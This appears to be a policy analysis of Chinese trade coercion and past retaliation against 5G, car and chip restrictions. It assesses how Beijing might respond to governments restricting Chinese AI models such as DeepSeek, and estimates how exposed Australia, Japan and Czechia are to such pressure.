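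The damage to the whole economy was limited because China bought only about 1% of Lithuania's exports and partners helped. Melanie Hart, who led the American response at the State Department, told the book launch that Lithuania's farm exports to the United States rose 19% in a year, partly because of an American egg shortage. After China cancelled about $300 million of export credits, the US Export-Import Bank offered $600 million. A year of blocked exports didn't make Lithuanian companies avoid Chinese suppliers, and their imports from China in 2023 were slightly above the level before the dispute.

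**Japan.** In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China told its citizens not to travel to Japan, stopped buying Japanese seafood and, from early 2026, restricted exports to Japanese companies. Japan's imports of dysprosium ore, which is needed for magnets that work at high temperatures, fell 82% in the first half of 2026, according to Chinese experts whom Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) links to. These experts present the fall as proof that Japan depends on China, so they have a reason to overstate it. *China's Use of Economic Punishment*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, considers Japan unlikely to revise its statements on Taiwan.

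### Why some losses stay small

Australian coal exporters did much better than lobster exporters after both lost their Chinese customers in the same dispute. Coal can be stored in a port and sold to power stations and steelworks in many countries. Live lobsters don't survive long delays, and few other buyers paid as much as Chinese ones. Food is a frequent target partly because a customs delay can destroy a shipment. It also takes a long time to disprove the health claim behind an import rule, and China can lift the rule overnight when the dispute ends.

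Exporters who find new buyers don't always recover their old income. Australian winemakers had earned a premium in China, and when they sent the wine elsewhere, the extra supply pushed prices down in those markets too. An exporter that redirects every bottle at two-thirds of the old price still loses a third of its revenue from those sales. Chinese consumers may also get used to other products. In 2023, Australian exports to China of the affected goods, apart from barley, were still well below their earlier level. Some apparent diversification is also indirect trade with China, in which a third country buys the goods and resells them there. This helps the exporter but leaves its country as dependent on China as before.

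The Russian case in the OECD study involved much greater dependence. In 2013 and 2014, while Moldova was negotiating an agreement with the European Union, Russia restricted up to 31% of Moldova's goods exports to Russia. Russia had been buying, on average, 78% of Moldova's exports of the products it banned outright. Fresh fruit growers struggled to find buyers within reach, but wine and spirits exports shifted permanently towards the EU. Winemakers were better prepared because Russia had already banned their products in 2006, and by 2012 they sent only about 30% of their exports there. Moldova signed the EU agreement despite the restrictions, and trade agreements cut the average tariff on its exports from 6.3% to 1.4%. By 2021 Russia took 9% of Moldova's goods exports, down from 28% ten years earlier, which left it with much less power to coerce Moldova through trade.

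China's own needs also limit the damage. China kept buying huge amounts of Australian iron ore throughout the dispute because its steelmakers could not replace the ore. Lithuanian base metals still reached China in the worst months, and chemical exports recovered quickly. Wu and Lo list how easily Chinese buyers can do without a product (the elasticity of Chinese demand) among the factors that decide whether coercion works. For the same total exports to China, a country that sells wine, seafood and holidays therefore has more to fear than one that sells mostly ores and industrial components.

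Pressure on multinational companies can make the losses much larger. China reportedly warned firms such as Continental, the German car-parts maker, that they would lose access to the Chinese market if they kept trading with Lithuanian companies. Hackenbroich writes that this approach left no written record but seemed to have some success. Lithuania sold little to China but much more to the rest of the EU, often as parts for larger companies' products. If many of these companies had complied, Lithuania could have lost far more than its direct exports to China, so a government that counts only those exports would miss this risk.

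Even a small national loss can be politically dangerous. According to the OECD, a coercing state may pick products from a politician's home region or from a sector with good lobbyists. The 6% of Australian exports that China restricted came from particular towns and industries, where people could blame the government for their losses. Australian ministers helped the affected industries find new markets and assured business leaders that the government would limit the damage. This kept large companies on the government's side, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments that expect pressure could prepare such support early, since most of the damage comes in the first months.

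### When China withholds supply

Withholding supplies can do more damage than closing a market, because a factory that lacks one small part may have to stop production. Export controls are now Beijing's most popular coercive tool, according to a survey by the Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank.

In 2010, during a diplomatic dispute with Japan, China reportedly restricted rare-earth shipments without announcing it. Japan usually took about half of China's rare-earth exports, but its share fell to 18% in October and 11% in November. Shipments recovered strongly in December, after the two governments had settled the dispute. Japan then bought from a wider range of countries, although the OECD could not establish how much of this was new supply and how much was rerouted Chinese material. Beijing also learned from the episode, bringing its fragmented rare-earth industry under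 tighter state control and beginning to see its dominance as a strategic asset, according to the Singapore study. Japan's dysprosium imports still collapsed when the next cut came 15 years later.

The rare-earth licences of April 2025 affected far more countries. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for about a week that May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan. The dispute was between Beijing and Washington, but European companies needed the same licences. After a summit in Beijing in July, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke of "significant strain on some European companies", Euronews (2025) reported. The EU had urged China to lift the restrictions, according to *25th EU-China summit*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). China kept them but agreed to a new procedure for dealing with delays.

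The United States made larger concessions more quickly than any of the five countries in the table. In the truce of October 2025, within weeks of China's announcement of wider controls, Washington suspended for a year a new rule that had extended its export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies on its blacklist. This directly changed American security policy. But the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs and other issues, so nobody can say exactly how much of the concession was made in exchange for magnets. Bohman, Wong and Ferguson (2025), in *China's sanctions gambit*, found that in the first half of 2025 Beijing also combined opaque import restrictions with newer formal tools and showed that it could impose severe costs on particular American firms.

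The EU negotiated its own terms in Beijing on 8 and 9 October 2026. China said it was willing to keep easing licences for rare earths and permanent magnets through a fast-track procedure, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026). In return, the EU would work with its member states on priority licences for dual-use goods going to China. Both sides agreed to give notice before adding each other's companies to their export control lists, and to clarify how companies are added or removed. The Chinese text of the joint statement, in Wallstreetcn's *中欧贸易投资磋商联合声明* (2026), sets no deadline for licence decisions and guarantees no quantity. It also records the EU's assurance that its guidance on financing inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, is not aimed at any particular country.

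A week later, China's commerce ministry said it would keep approving licences for Europe even if its truce with the United States expired in January (Stenlund, *Glädjebesked för EU*, 2026). This makes Europe less vulnerable to a dispute between China and the United States. But the ministry also said it hoped Europe would reciprocate on licences for Chinese buyers, and it still decides each application. Euronews' *EU's China trade breakthrough risks taking pressure off Beijing* (2026) reported fears that Brussels would ease pressure on China. If the EU later restricted PRC-origin AI systems, Beijing could respond by processing magnet licences more slowly.

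### Does coercion usually fail?

None of the five countries in the table reversed the decision that had angered Beijing. By this narrow test, the claim that coercion usually fails is correct, and the Singapore study confirms that a growing literature supports it. But Norway and South Korea made promises about the future, and Australia made some concessions, so by Cha's wider test China achieved something in three of the five cases.

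The wider test is easy to misuse because a government may stay silent for many reasons. China imposed Hong Kong's national security law in June 2020 and stopped buying German pork that September, after African swine fever had reached Germany. Those dates don't fit Cha's testimony to Congress that Germany said nothing about the law after China had embargoed its pork. Norway's refusal to meet the Dalai Lama is better evidence because it came during the dispute and concerned the same issue, Beijing's treatment of its critics.

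A more serious objection to the claim is that the data rarely include governments that yield to a warning, which can make coercion look less effective than it is. Suppose 100 governments consider a policy that Beijing dislikes, and 30 drop it out of fear. China punishes ten of the 70 that go ahead, and two of those ten reverse course. A researcher who studies only the ten punished governments would find that coercion works 20% of the time. But China has prevented or reversed 32 of the 100 policies, 30 of them without punishing anyone.

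There is little evidence of these missing cases, but Hart recalled that after the State Department helped Lithuania, other countries came "banging down the door". They were considering policies that Beijing would dislike and wanted to know whether they would get the same help. Fear had evidently been holding those policies back. Hart's team also saw many similar threats, as many as three from different countries in a week. Her account suggests that the public record is far from complete, but it can't show how many policies governments have abandoned, because she named none of these countries and was describing the success of her own programme.

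*Just Do It* (2024), which uses data on Chinese sanctions and official statements from 1990 to 2023, reports that China generally imposes sanctions without an explicit threat, except for its announced sanctions over American arms sales to Taiwan. If so, relatively few governments can have yielded to a specific ultimatum. They may still have yielded to a vague warning, or after seeing another country punished, which the OECD calls a "chill effect". For example, some governments may have quietly decided against a Taiwanese office after seeing China punish Lithuania.

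The missing cases do not prove that coercion works, however, because governments drop policies for many reasons. Assuming that most of them acted out of fear can make China look powerful. Some of the fear may also be exaggerated. Hart found that leaders often overestimated the range of goods China could use against them, and that an accurate list of likely targets helped them decide.

The same datasets are even worse for estimating how likely China is to apply pressure at all. In the invented example, China punished ten of the 70 governments that went ahead, or one in seven. A dataset of coercion cases would leave out the 60 that went unpunished. It would also leave out South Korea's block on DeepSeek, which seems to have brought nothing worse than a warning. To estimate the risk of restricting Chinese AI, a government needs to list the countries that restricted Chinese technology and check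 which of them China punished.

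## How China has answered earlier limits on its technology

Governments have restricted Chinese technology since at least 2018. China has retaliated against some of them through trade, threatened others without acting, and responded to many restrictions only with complaints from its foreign ministry.

### Mobile networks

Australia was the first country to keep Chinese suppliers out of its 5G mobile networks. In August 2018 its government told operators that they might breach their legal duty to protect their networks if they bought from companies likely to take orders from a foreign government. The guidance named no company or country, but Huawei announced the same day that the government had excluded both it and ZTE. China's commerce ministry called the decision wrong. A few months later, Australian coal began to face unusually long delays at Chinese ports, and Reuters reported that customs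 officers in Dalian had stopped clearing it. Beijing said it was checking the coal's quality.

Nobody has established that 5G caused the delays. But in November 2020, during the trade dispute over the COVID-19 inquiry, China's embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances that included the exclusion of Huawei and ZTE. Beijing still held the decision against Australia two years later and had not accepted the rule as neutral, despite its neutral wording.

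Sweden's telecoms regulator named Huawei and ZTE in the conditions it published in October 2020 for an auction of 5G frequencies. Winning operators could not install new equipment from either company in the central parts of their networks, and they had to remove what they already had by January 2025. China's foreign ministry urged Sweden to reverse the decision or risk harm to Swedish companies in China. Ericsson was the most exposed of them, and its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, lobbied Swedish ministers against the ban even though it shut out Huawei, his main competitor.

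In July 2021 the state-owned operator China Mobile gave Ericsson about 2% of a large 5G contract, compared with about 11% a year earlier. Ericsson's sales in mainland China were SEK 2.5 billion lower in the second quarter of 2021 than a year before, and SEK 3.6 billion lower in the third. The second-quarter fall was 4% to 5% of the company's total quarterly sales. However, its full-year sales hardly changed, at about SEK 232 billion, because it sold more in other countries.

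Beijing never described this as a sanction, and a state-owned operator is free to prefer Chinese suppliers. Ericsson had warned investors that the Swedish decision might reduce its market share in China, so the link is likely. But Sweden and China were also in a dispute over Gui Minhai, a Swedish bookseller whom a Chinese court had sentenced to ten years in prison, so 5G may not have been the only reason.

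Britain went further than Sweden and seems to have faced less retaliation. In July 2020 it banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove all of it by the end of 2027. Ministers expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay the network by two to three years. China's foreign ministry promised to protect Chinese companies, but China announced no trade measure against British exporters over Huawei, even though it was also angry with Britain about Hong Kong. One possible reason is that Britain had no large equipment maker that Chinese operators could stop buying from. Another is that Britain justified its decision partly by new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, so China could put much of the blame on the United States.

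France and Finland chose rules that name no country. Since 2019, French operators have needed the prime minister's authorisation for 5G equipment. The head of France's cybersecurity agency said in 2020 that there would be no total ban on Huawei. But operators received shorter authorisations for Huawei equipment than for European equipment, which amounted to a gradual phase-out in much of the network. Finland's law, passed in December 2020, lets the authorities order the removal of equipment from critical parts of a network if it endangers national security. China announced no trade measure against either country over these rules.

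Finland's Nokia is an unusually close comparison for Ericsson because both sell the same kind of equipment to the same Chinese customers. In the tender that cut Ericsson to about 2%, Nokia won about 4%, after winning no 5G radio contracts in China the year before. This is the best evidence that a country-neutral rule reduces the risk of retaliation. But Finland had also excluded less Chinese equipment than Sweden, so Beijing may have been responding to how much was excluded rather than to the wording of the rule. Nokia's advantage did not last. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the two companies' combined share of China's mobile network market had fallen from about 12% in 2020 to 4% in 2024, and that Chinese customers were submitting both companies' bids to opaque security reviews. Ericsson would probably have lost some of its Chinese business even if Sweden had never named Huawei.

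### Medical devices, cars and chips

China closely copied the European Union's restrictions on medical device procurement when it responded to them. In January 2025 the European Commission concluded that 87% of the Chinese public contracts it had examined disadvantaged foreign devices or suppliers. In June it used the International Procurement Instrument for the first time. This 2022 regulation lets it close European tenders to companies from countries that close theirs. The Commission excluded Chinese companies from contracts worth more than €5 million and capped Chinese inputs in winning bids at 50%. In July China's finance ministry excluded EU companies from contracts worth more than 45 million yuan, nearly the same amount, and set a 50% cap on EU content in bids from other foreign companies. It exempted European companies that manufacture in China, which gave other European companies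 a reason to move production there.

If China matched a middle power's AI restriction by barring that country's AI models from Chinese public contracts, it would do little harm, because hardly any middle power sells models for those contracts. To cause a noticeable loss, Beijing would have to target a different product, as it did in the dispute over electric cars.

That dispute began in October 2023, when the Commission opened an inquiry into subsidies for electric cars made in China. After collecting evidence for a year, it imposed extra duties based on how much support each manufacturer had received. BYD's rate was 17% and SAIC's 35.3%, while Tesla, which exports cars from Shanghai, got 7.8%. The duties also applied to American and European companies that built the cars in China. World Trade Organization rules allow such duties.

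China retaliated despite the evidence. It opened inquiries into European brandy in January 2024, pork that June, and dairy products in August, a day after the Commission published its planned final duty rates for cars. EU governments voted on the car duties on 4 October. Ten were in favour, five were against and twelve abstained, which was enough for the duties to take effect. Four days after the vote, China announced provisional measures against brandy. Nearly all of the brandy came from France, which had supported the duties. Spain, a leading exporter of pork to China, asked the Commission to reconsider and abstained in the vote.

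China later reduced the damage. In December 2025 it set final duties on pork of at most 19.8%, down from a provisional maximum of 62.4%. The maximum on dairy products fell from 42.7% to 11.7%. Brandy producers faced duties of up to 34.9%, but many avoided them by agreeing to minimum prices. The Commission's careful procedure may have helped, since Beijing answered with formal inquiries that exporters could contest rather than sudden customs problems. The size of the European market probably helped too.

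Canada held no comparable inquiry before it put a 100% surtax on Chinese electric cars in October 2024. In March 2025 China imposed duties of 100% on Canadian canola oil, canola meal and peas, and 25% on pork and seafood. In August it added a 75.8% deposit on canola seed. In January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a duty of 6.1%, and expected much lower canola duties in return. Canada had reversed part of its decision, which Norway, South Korea, Australia, Lithuania and Japan had not done. But Canada was also looking for new customers because of American tariffs, which made it especially vulnerable to China's pressure.

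China can act quickly when a dispute concerns ownership. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Within days China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished chips. The company finishes roughly 70% of its products in China, so carmakers around the world soon ran short of cheap but essential parts. Honda had to stop production in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended the order giving it control on 19 November.

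### Restrictions on Chinese AI since January 2025

Compared with these disputes, the restrictions on Chinese AI have been quiet. Nearly all of them concern DeepSeek.

| Government | Legal instrument | Whom it names | China's reply | Trade measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | Data-protection order | DeepSeek | None found | None found |
| Taiwan, February 2025 | Ban on use by government departments | DeepSeek | None found | None found |
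| Australia, February 2025 | Mandatory direction under the government's security policy | DeepSeek | None found | None found |
| South Korea, February 2025 | Blocks by ministries, and a suspension of new downloads under data-protection rules | DeepSeek | Told Seoul not to "politicize" trade | None found |
| Germany, June 2025 | Data-protection commissioner's request to Apple and Google | DeepSeek | None found | None found |
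| Czechia, July 2025 | Warning under the Cyber Security Act, and a government resolution | DeepSeek and affiliates | None found | None found |
| Netherlands, by July 2025 | Ban on use by civil servants | Applies a policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes | None found | None found |
| United States, July 2026 | Exclusion and removal order under a 2018 supply-chain law | DeepSeek and affiliates | Demanded withdrawal and threatened measures | None found by early December 2026 |

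Beijing probably objected to more of these restrictions than the table records, because its foreign ministry answers journalists' questions at regular briefings. An announced trade measure would be harder to miss, though customs delays could still go unnoticed.

Seven of the eight restrictions name a company rather than a country, and Australia's is typical. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Direction Update* (2025) requires government bodies to prevent the use or installation of DeepSeek's products. The department's *Protective security directions under PSPF* shows that it issued a similar direction against Kaspersky, a Russian security company, seventeen days later. The second direction gave the government some grounds for saying that it had not singled out China. Global Trade Alert's *Australia*, an entry in a database of trade measures, classes the DeepSeek direction as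 a procurement restriction on a specific firm, with no end date. Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* reports that in late 2025 the government also told many of its agencies to remove everything on a general "Deny List" by 31 October. China had lifted the last major barriers from its earlier trade dispute with Australia only weeks before the DeepSeek ban, and it did not restore them.

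Data-protection rules can give a company a way back into the market. DeepSeek admitted overlooking some of South Korea's requirements, and its service became available again at the end of April 2025, about ten weeks after new downloads stopped, according to Insurance Journal. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) lists South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries among those that had separately blocked the service on their own computers. In Italy, the antitrust authority closed a separate case about false information after DeepSeek accepted binding commitments. When a company can solve the problem itself, Beijing has less reason to treat it as a dispute between governments.

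Czechia objected more openly to Chinese jurisdiction. NÚKIB (2025), the Czech cybersecurity agency, cited Chinese authorities' legal access to data and a cyberattack on the Czech foreign ministry that Prague attributed to a group linked to China. The Record also reported that Czech analysts found DeepSeek storing user data in Russia as well as China. The agency's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), issued under section 12 of the Cyber Security Act, covers apps, websites and programming interfaces. It exempts security research and DeepSeek's open-source language models, according to Charles University's *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products* (2025), which was addressed to staff and students. The exemption fits the stated risk fairly well, since the agency was worried mainly about data reaching DeepSeek.

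The Czech government had already stopped using Huawei and ZTE products in 2018 after a similar warning, according to AP's *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025). Later in 2025, NÚKIB issued a broader warning about technologies that send data to China, Hong Kong or Macau, or that can be administered from there. The warning is not a ban, but organisations under the cybersecurity law have to include the threat in their risk assessments and choose suitable safeguards.

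Czech President Petr Pavel met the Dalai Lama in India in late July 2025, less than three weeks after the DeepSeek warning, and in August China broke off all contact with him. There is no sign that Beijing reacted as strongly to the ban on DeepSeek. A single comparison can't prove much, but it suggests that Beijing cared much less about a government's choice of chatbot than about Tibet, which it considers a matter of sovereignty.

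The Dutch rule covers a category of countries rather than one company. India's finance ministry was even more neutral, and Beijing would find it hard to call its policy discriminatory, since it asked staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work because either could expose confidential documents.

### The American order and China's warning

The American order is the most recent limit and drew the sharpest reply. It applies to 102 civilian agencies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Agencies can ask for an exception if they have a "compelling justification", such as a critical task they could not otherwise perform. The order does not cover national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, as Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders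 Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains.

Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, notes that some of the reasons Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave for the ban could also apply to American models, because every chatbot receives whatever its users type. Other reasons depend on DeepSeek's location in China. But the order names no other Chinese developer, even though American officials have similar worries about Alibaba and Moonshot. It therefore does not affect companies with far larger international businesses than DeepSeek's.

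China's commerce ministry replied on 20 October 2026 that it was strongly dissatisfied, called the order discriminatory and demanded its withdrawal. It also asked Washington to use the two countries' new AI dialogue to manage such disagreements. The full Chinese text, in 凤凰网's *美国发布针对DeepSeek的禁令，商务部回应* (2026), ends with a threat to take all necessary measures if any act substantively harms China's interests. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) keeps that condition in English. *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (闫, 2026) drops it, which makes the threat sound more definite, and a foreign ministry that read only this shorter version could easily overestimate how close Beijing was to acting.

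By early December 2026 China had announced no countermeasure to the order, and its most visible moves kept earlier measures against American companies suspended. On 9 November it extended its suspension of measures against 11 American companies on the unreliable entity list, and Chinese firms could apply to do business with them. The same day it extended its suspension of export controls on another group of 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Both extensions last two months, so Beijing could punish the United States in January by letting them lapse, without writing a new measure. If it did, it would be hard to tell whether DeepSeek was the reason.

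China had responded much faster in June, when it imposed export controls on ten American entities after the United States added companies to its list of Chinese military companies. The ten included drone makers and two companies central to America's attempt to produce its own rare earths, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth (Xinhua, *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list*, 2026). China was therefore willing to retaliate against the United States in 2026, which makes its restraint over DeepSeek more informative.

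China most likely held back because the order did it almost no harm. ChinaTechNews notes that no public disclosures showed federal agencies using DeepSeek in their systems before the order. Timing may also explain the restraint, because Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November and neither side wanted to spoil the meeting. Both explanations could be true. A middle power could expect the same restraint if the lack of harm was the deciding factor, but if the summit was, it has no such meeting with Xi to protect it.

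The indirect cost could grow, because experts in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected the order to influence software firms and cloud providers that it does not bind. A lot of business is at stake. Zhang cites CNBC data showing that Chinese models processed more than 30% of the tokens that American companies used through OpenRouter in every week since early February 2026, and as much as 46% in one week. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst interviewed by Zhang, saw the order as part of a wider American effort to make Chinese models risky for private companies. But Ma expected little effect on the models' worldwide adoption, because anyone can download them. If American companies do start to abandon Chinese models, Beijing could argue that its condition of substantive harm has been met.

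Earlier in the year, the White House held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which limits what American firms may sell to them. An interagency committee had recommended the listing, but the White House did not want to raise tensions before Trump's visit to China, according to TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, which summarises a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. TechRadar adds that China could have responded by restricting rare earth exports, and that American users of cheap Chinese models might also have objected.

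Beijing didn't need to carry out a threat here, and may not have needed to make one. Washington later removed DeepSeek from government computers but did not restrict DeepSeek's access to American suppliers. If fear of escalation can restrain the United States, it can certainly restrain a smaller country.

### How much a government can infer

Eight restrictions without a known trade measure are too few to show that the risk of retaliation is low. If each restriction had the same chance p of provoking a trade measure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in eight would be (1 − p)⁸. If p were 25%, as in the invented example of a government weighing a restriction, the chance of no retaliation in all eight cases would still be 10%. That chance falls below 5% only when p exceeds about 31%. The record therefore makes a high risk unlikely, but it is consistent with a risk of either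 2% or 20%.

The cases are not really independent, either. Most date from 2025, when American tariffs gave Beijing a strong reason to stay on good terms with other trading partners. It may be less patient once that reason disappears. Taiwan adds little to the count because China constantly pressures it for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

The more serious limitation is that most of these restrictions covered only official use. They took little or no revenue from DeepSeek, whereas the 5G bans and the car duties threatened large sales. Within a few months, China apparently ignored the Dutch rule for civil servants but cut off Nexperia's chips. This pattern is consistent with Beijing responding to the commercial cost of a restriction. But the expensive restrictions were also the most public, so Beijing may care about humiliation as well as money.

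Britain is a partial exception, because its ban shut Huawei out of a valuable market and China announced no trade measure. India is a greater exception. In June 2020, after a border clash killed 20 of its soldiers, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps nationwide. TikTok alone had around 200 million users there. China complained that the ban might break World Trade Organization rules, but announced no trade measure. This is the closest precedent for a market-wide ban on Chinese software, but it is risky to rely on, because the border conflict dominated relations between the two countries, India sold relatively little to China that Beijing could block, and China had not yet built most of the export controls it uses today.

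Writing a restriction without naming a country seems to help less than governments hope. Australia's 5G guidance named no country or company, but Beijing still listed it as a grievance. The EU's car duties rested on a year of evidence and still led to Chinese duties on brandy, pork and dairy products. Finland and France fared better, but they also left Chinese suppliers more room. Beijing will probably see a neutral rule as a ban if it removes Chinese companies from a market. A neutral rule helps more when companies can meet its requirements, as DeepSeek did in South Korea, because the restriction then ends without either government backing down.

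A government that only wants DeepSeek off its own computers can therefore expect a complaint from China and probably nothing more. There is no direct precedent for stopping private companies from paying Alibaba or DeepSeek for hosted services. A government that wants to do so should plan for losses like those Ericsson and Canada's canola farmers suffered, and find out beforehand which of its exporters or manufacturers China could hurt.

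## Measuring a country's exposure, to China and to the United States

Exposure is the loss a country would suffer if China applied pressure, after allowing for other buyers and suppliers. In the decision rule it is L × (1 − d), where L is the gross loss and d is the share recovered through trade diversion. No statistical office publishes this number, so a government considering restrictions on Chinese AI has to estimate it from several indicators.

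| Indicator | Where the data come from | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exports sold to China, and who else would buy | Customs records, the UN's Comtrade database | Services, and goods that reach China through another country |
| Critical inputs with no quick substitute | Customs records by product, surveys of manufacturers | Chinese parts inside goods from elsewhere |
| National firms' sales and plants in China | Annual reports, surveys of foreign subsidiaries | Firms that don't report China separately |
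| Use of Chinese AI models | Download counts, model marketplaces, company surveys | The user's country, and models inside other products |

The share of a country's exports that goes to China is the easiest measure to find, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to sell the same goods elsewhere. Comparing it, product by product, with the country's share of China's imports helps. A country that sells nearly all its lobsters to China but supplies only a small part of the lobster China eats is badly exposed. If both shares are high, blocking the trade would hurt China too. Customs records also leave out services, such as the education bought by Chinese students, who make up nearly a quarter of Australia's foreign students.

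Inputs are harder to assess because losing even a very cheap one can do serious damage. In autumn 2021 China curbed exports of urea because of a shortage at home. South Korea bought about 97% of its industrial urea from China, and modern diesel lorries won't run without a urea solution, so within weeks the shortage threatened the country's freight. Urea made up such a trivial part of South Korea's import bill that it would not have stood out in a ranking of imports by value. A better list would record China's share of the supply of each input, how long stocks would last and how long switching to a new supplier would take.

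Chinese researchers have done a similar exercise from China's side. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reports that they chose 63 technologies whose export China could restrict. They searched patent databases for fields where China may have an advantage, including more than 215,000 records on advanced materials alone, and experts then settled the final list. Patents are a weak guide to dependence because they show who invented a product, not whether a foreign factory could buy it elsewhere. A government can ask its own manufacturers directly whether they could find another supplier.

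Sales by subsidiaries in China don't appear in trade figures. Sales at the shops that Lotte lost during the missile-defence dispute would not have counted as South Korean exports.

A country's use of Chinese models enters the decision rule separately, through V, the value of the restriction. The more domestic firms use these models, the more the restriction would cost them and the lower V is, whether or not China retaliates. Data on use by country are poor. In January 2026, Microsoft published estimates of DeepSeek's share by country, which were highest in countries such as China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba, but such estimates capture little of the use of downloaded models. For example, the Tokyo company ABEJA built a Japanese-language model on Qwen, and its customers' use would not be counted as use of a Chinese model.

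### Australia: exports that China needs

China buys roughly a third of Australia's goods exports. Iron ore earned Australia about A$116 billion in the year to June 2025, and China bought more than four-fifths of it, worth about 3.5% of Australia's GDP. Australia would be among the most exposed countries if exposure were measured by gross loss alone.

But Australia supplies about 60% of the iron ore China imports. Brazil, the next largest exporter, ships only about half as much in total as Australia ships to China, and most of that already goes to China. Simandou, a mine in Guinea that began exporting in late 2025, should eventually produce about 120 million tonnes a year, a sixth of what Australia sends to China. If Beijing stopped buying Australian ore, it would have to close steelworks. K, China's own cost of applying pressure, is therefore the dominant term in Australia's case.

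The goods that China can do without are worth far less. The trade China targeted in 2020 was worth about A$20 billion a year, or 0.7% of Australia's current GDP. If exporters replaced 70% of that trade with sales elsewhere, a repeat would cost A$6 billion a year, or 0.2% of GDP. The 70% figure is an assumption, and it is optimistic for wine and lobster.

K can also fall. In September 2025 China's state-owned ore buyer reportedly told steelmakers to stop taking some cargoes from the Australian mining company BHP during a price dispute. By singling out one company, China could apply pressure without running short of ore. As the Simandou mine in Guinea grows and Chinese steel output declines, estimates based on the 2020 dispute will make Australia look safer than it is.

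### Japan: inputs that China controls

Japan sends about 17% of its exports to China, half the share that Australia does, but it is more vulnerable as a buyer than as a seller. After China restricted rare earths in 2010, Japan helped finance the Australian miner Lynas and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. But it still depended almost entirely on China for the rare earths dysprosium and terbium.

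Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at the Nomura Research Institute in Tokyo, estimated in January 2026 that a three-month cut in rare-earth supplies would cost Japan about ¥660 billion, and a year-long cut ¥2.6 trillion, or 0.43% of GDP. The second figure is almost exactly four times the first, so the calculation seems to leave out stockpiles and substitutes. The harm from a real cut would probably be small at first, grow much larger as stockpiles ran out, and then gradually shrink as substitutes arrived.

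For Japan, the most important term is d, the share of the loss that diversion recovers, because it starts close to zero. Based on Kiuchi's annual figure, raising d from 0.1 to 0.4 would save Japan ¥780 billion a year. Lynas began producing dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, and Japanese investors have a claim on much of its output, but new mines and refineries take years to build.

Japan is also unusual because China is already punishing it over Taiwan. By the end of June 2026, Beijing had put 40 Japanese organisations on its export control list and 40 more on its watch list. Because Japan is already bearing part of the loss, restricting Chinese AI might cost it less than Kiuchi's totals suggest. Beijing could still list more organisations, target the roughly 13,000 Japanese companies that operate in China, or make the AI restriction an obstacle to ending the dispute.

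South Korea is partly in both positions. Chinese electronics makers need South Korean memory chips, but South Korean battery makers depend on Chinese graphite, and Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory at a plant in Xi'an.

### Czechia: exposure through other people's factories

Only about 1% of Czech goods exports go directly to China. Goods exports are worth roughly 70% of Czech GDP, so even if Czechia lost the whole Chinese market and found no other buyers, the gross loss would be about 0.7% of GDP.

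Some Czech goods reach China inside German ones. Nearly a third of Czech exports go to Germany, which sent about 5% of its exports to China in 2025. If half of what Germany buys from Czechia ended up in German exports, and 5% of those went to China, China would indirectly account for another 0.8% of Czech exports. On this rough estimate, China's share of Czech exports is about twice what customs figures show, but still small. The OECD's data on trade in value added trace these flows properly, but are published several years late.

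A shortage of parts would be much worse. By the industry's own estimate, carmaking and its suppliers produce about a tenth of Czech GDP. If a missing component stopped all of that production for a month, Czechia would lose about 0.8% of GDP, more than from a year without Chinese customers. The shortage could hurt Czechia even if it didn't import the component itself. If a German plant stopped for lack of Nexperia's chips, it would also stop ordering Czech seats and headlights. Data on value added would not reveal this risk, because such a chip may cost only a few cents.

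Beijing has threatened Czech companies' sales in China before. In January 2020 its embassy in Prague warned that a planned visit to Taiwan by the president of the Czech Senate would hurt Škoda Auto, the lender Home Credit and the piano maker Petrof. The Senate president's successor made the trip that summer, and a Chinese customer cancelled an order for Petrof pianos worth about €200,000, which a Czech billionaire bought instead. The threat to Škoda has since lost most of its force because the company's sales in China fell, for commercial reasons, from 341,000 cars in 2018 to about 17,500 in 2024.

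L, the gross loss, matters most in the Czech calculation because it could be almost nothing or very large, depending on whether China presses German manufacturers as it reportedly did over Lithuania. The Czech government has little control over that, so it depends more on its European partners than Australia or Japan depends on any partner.

### If China withheld its models

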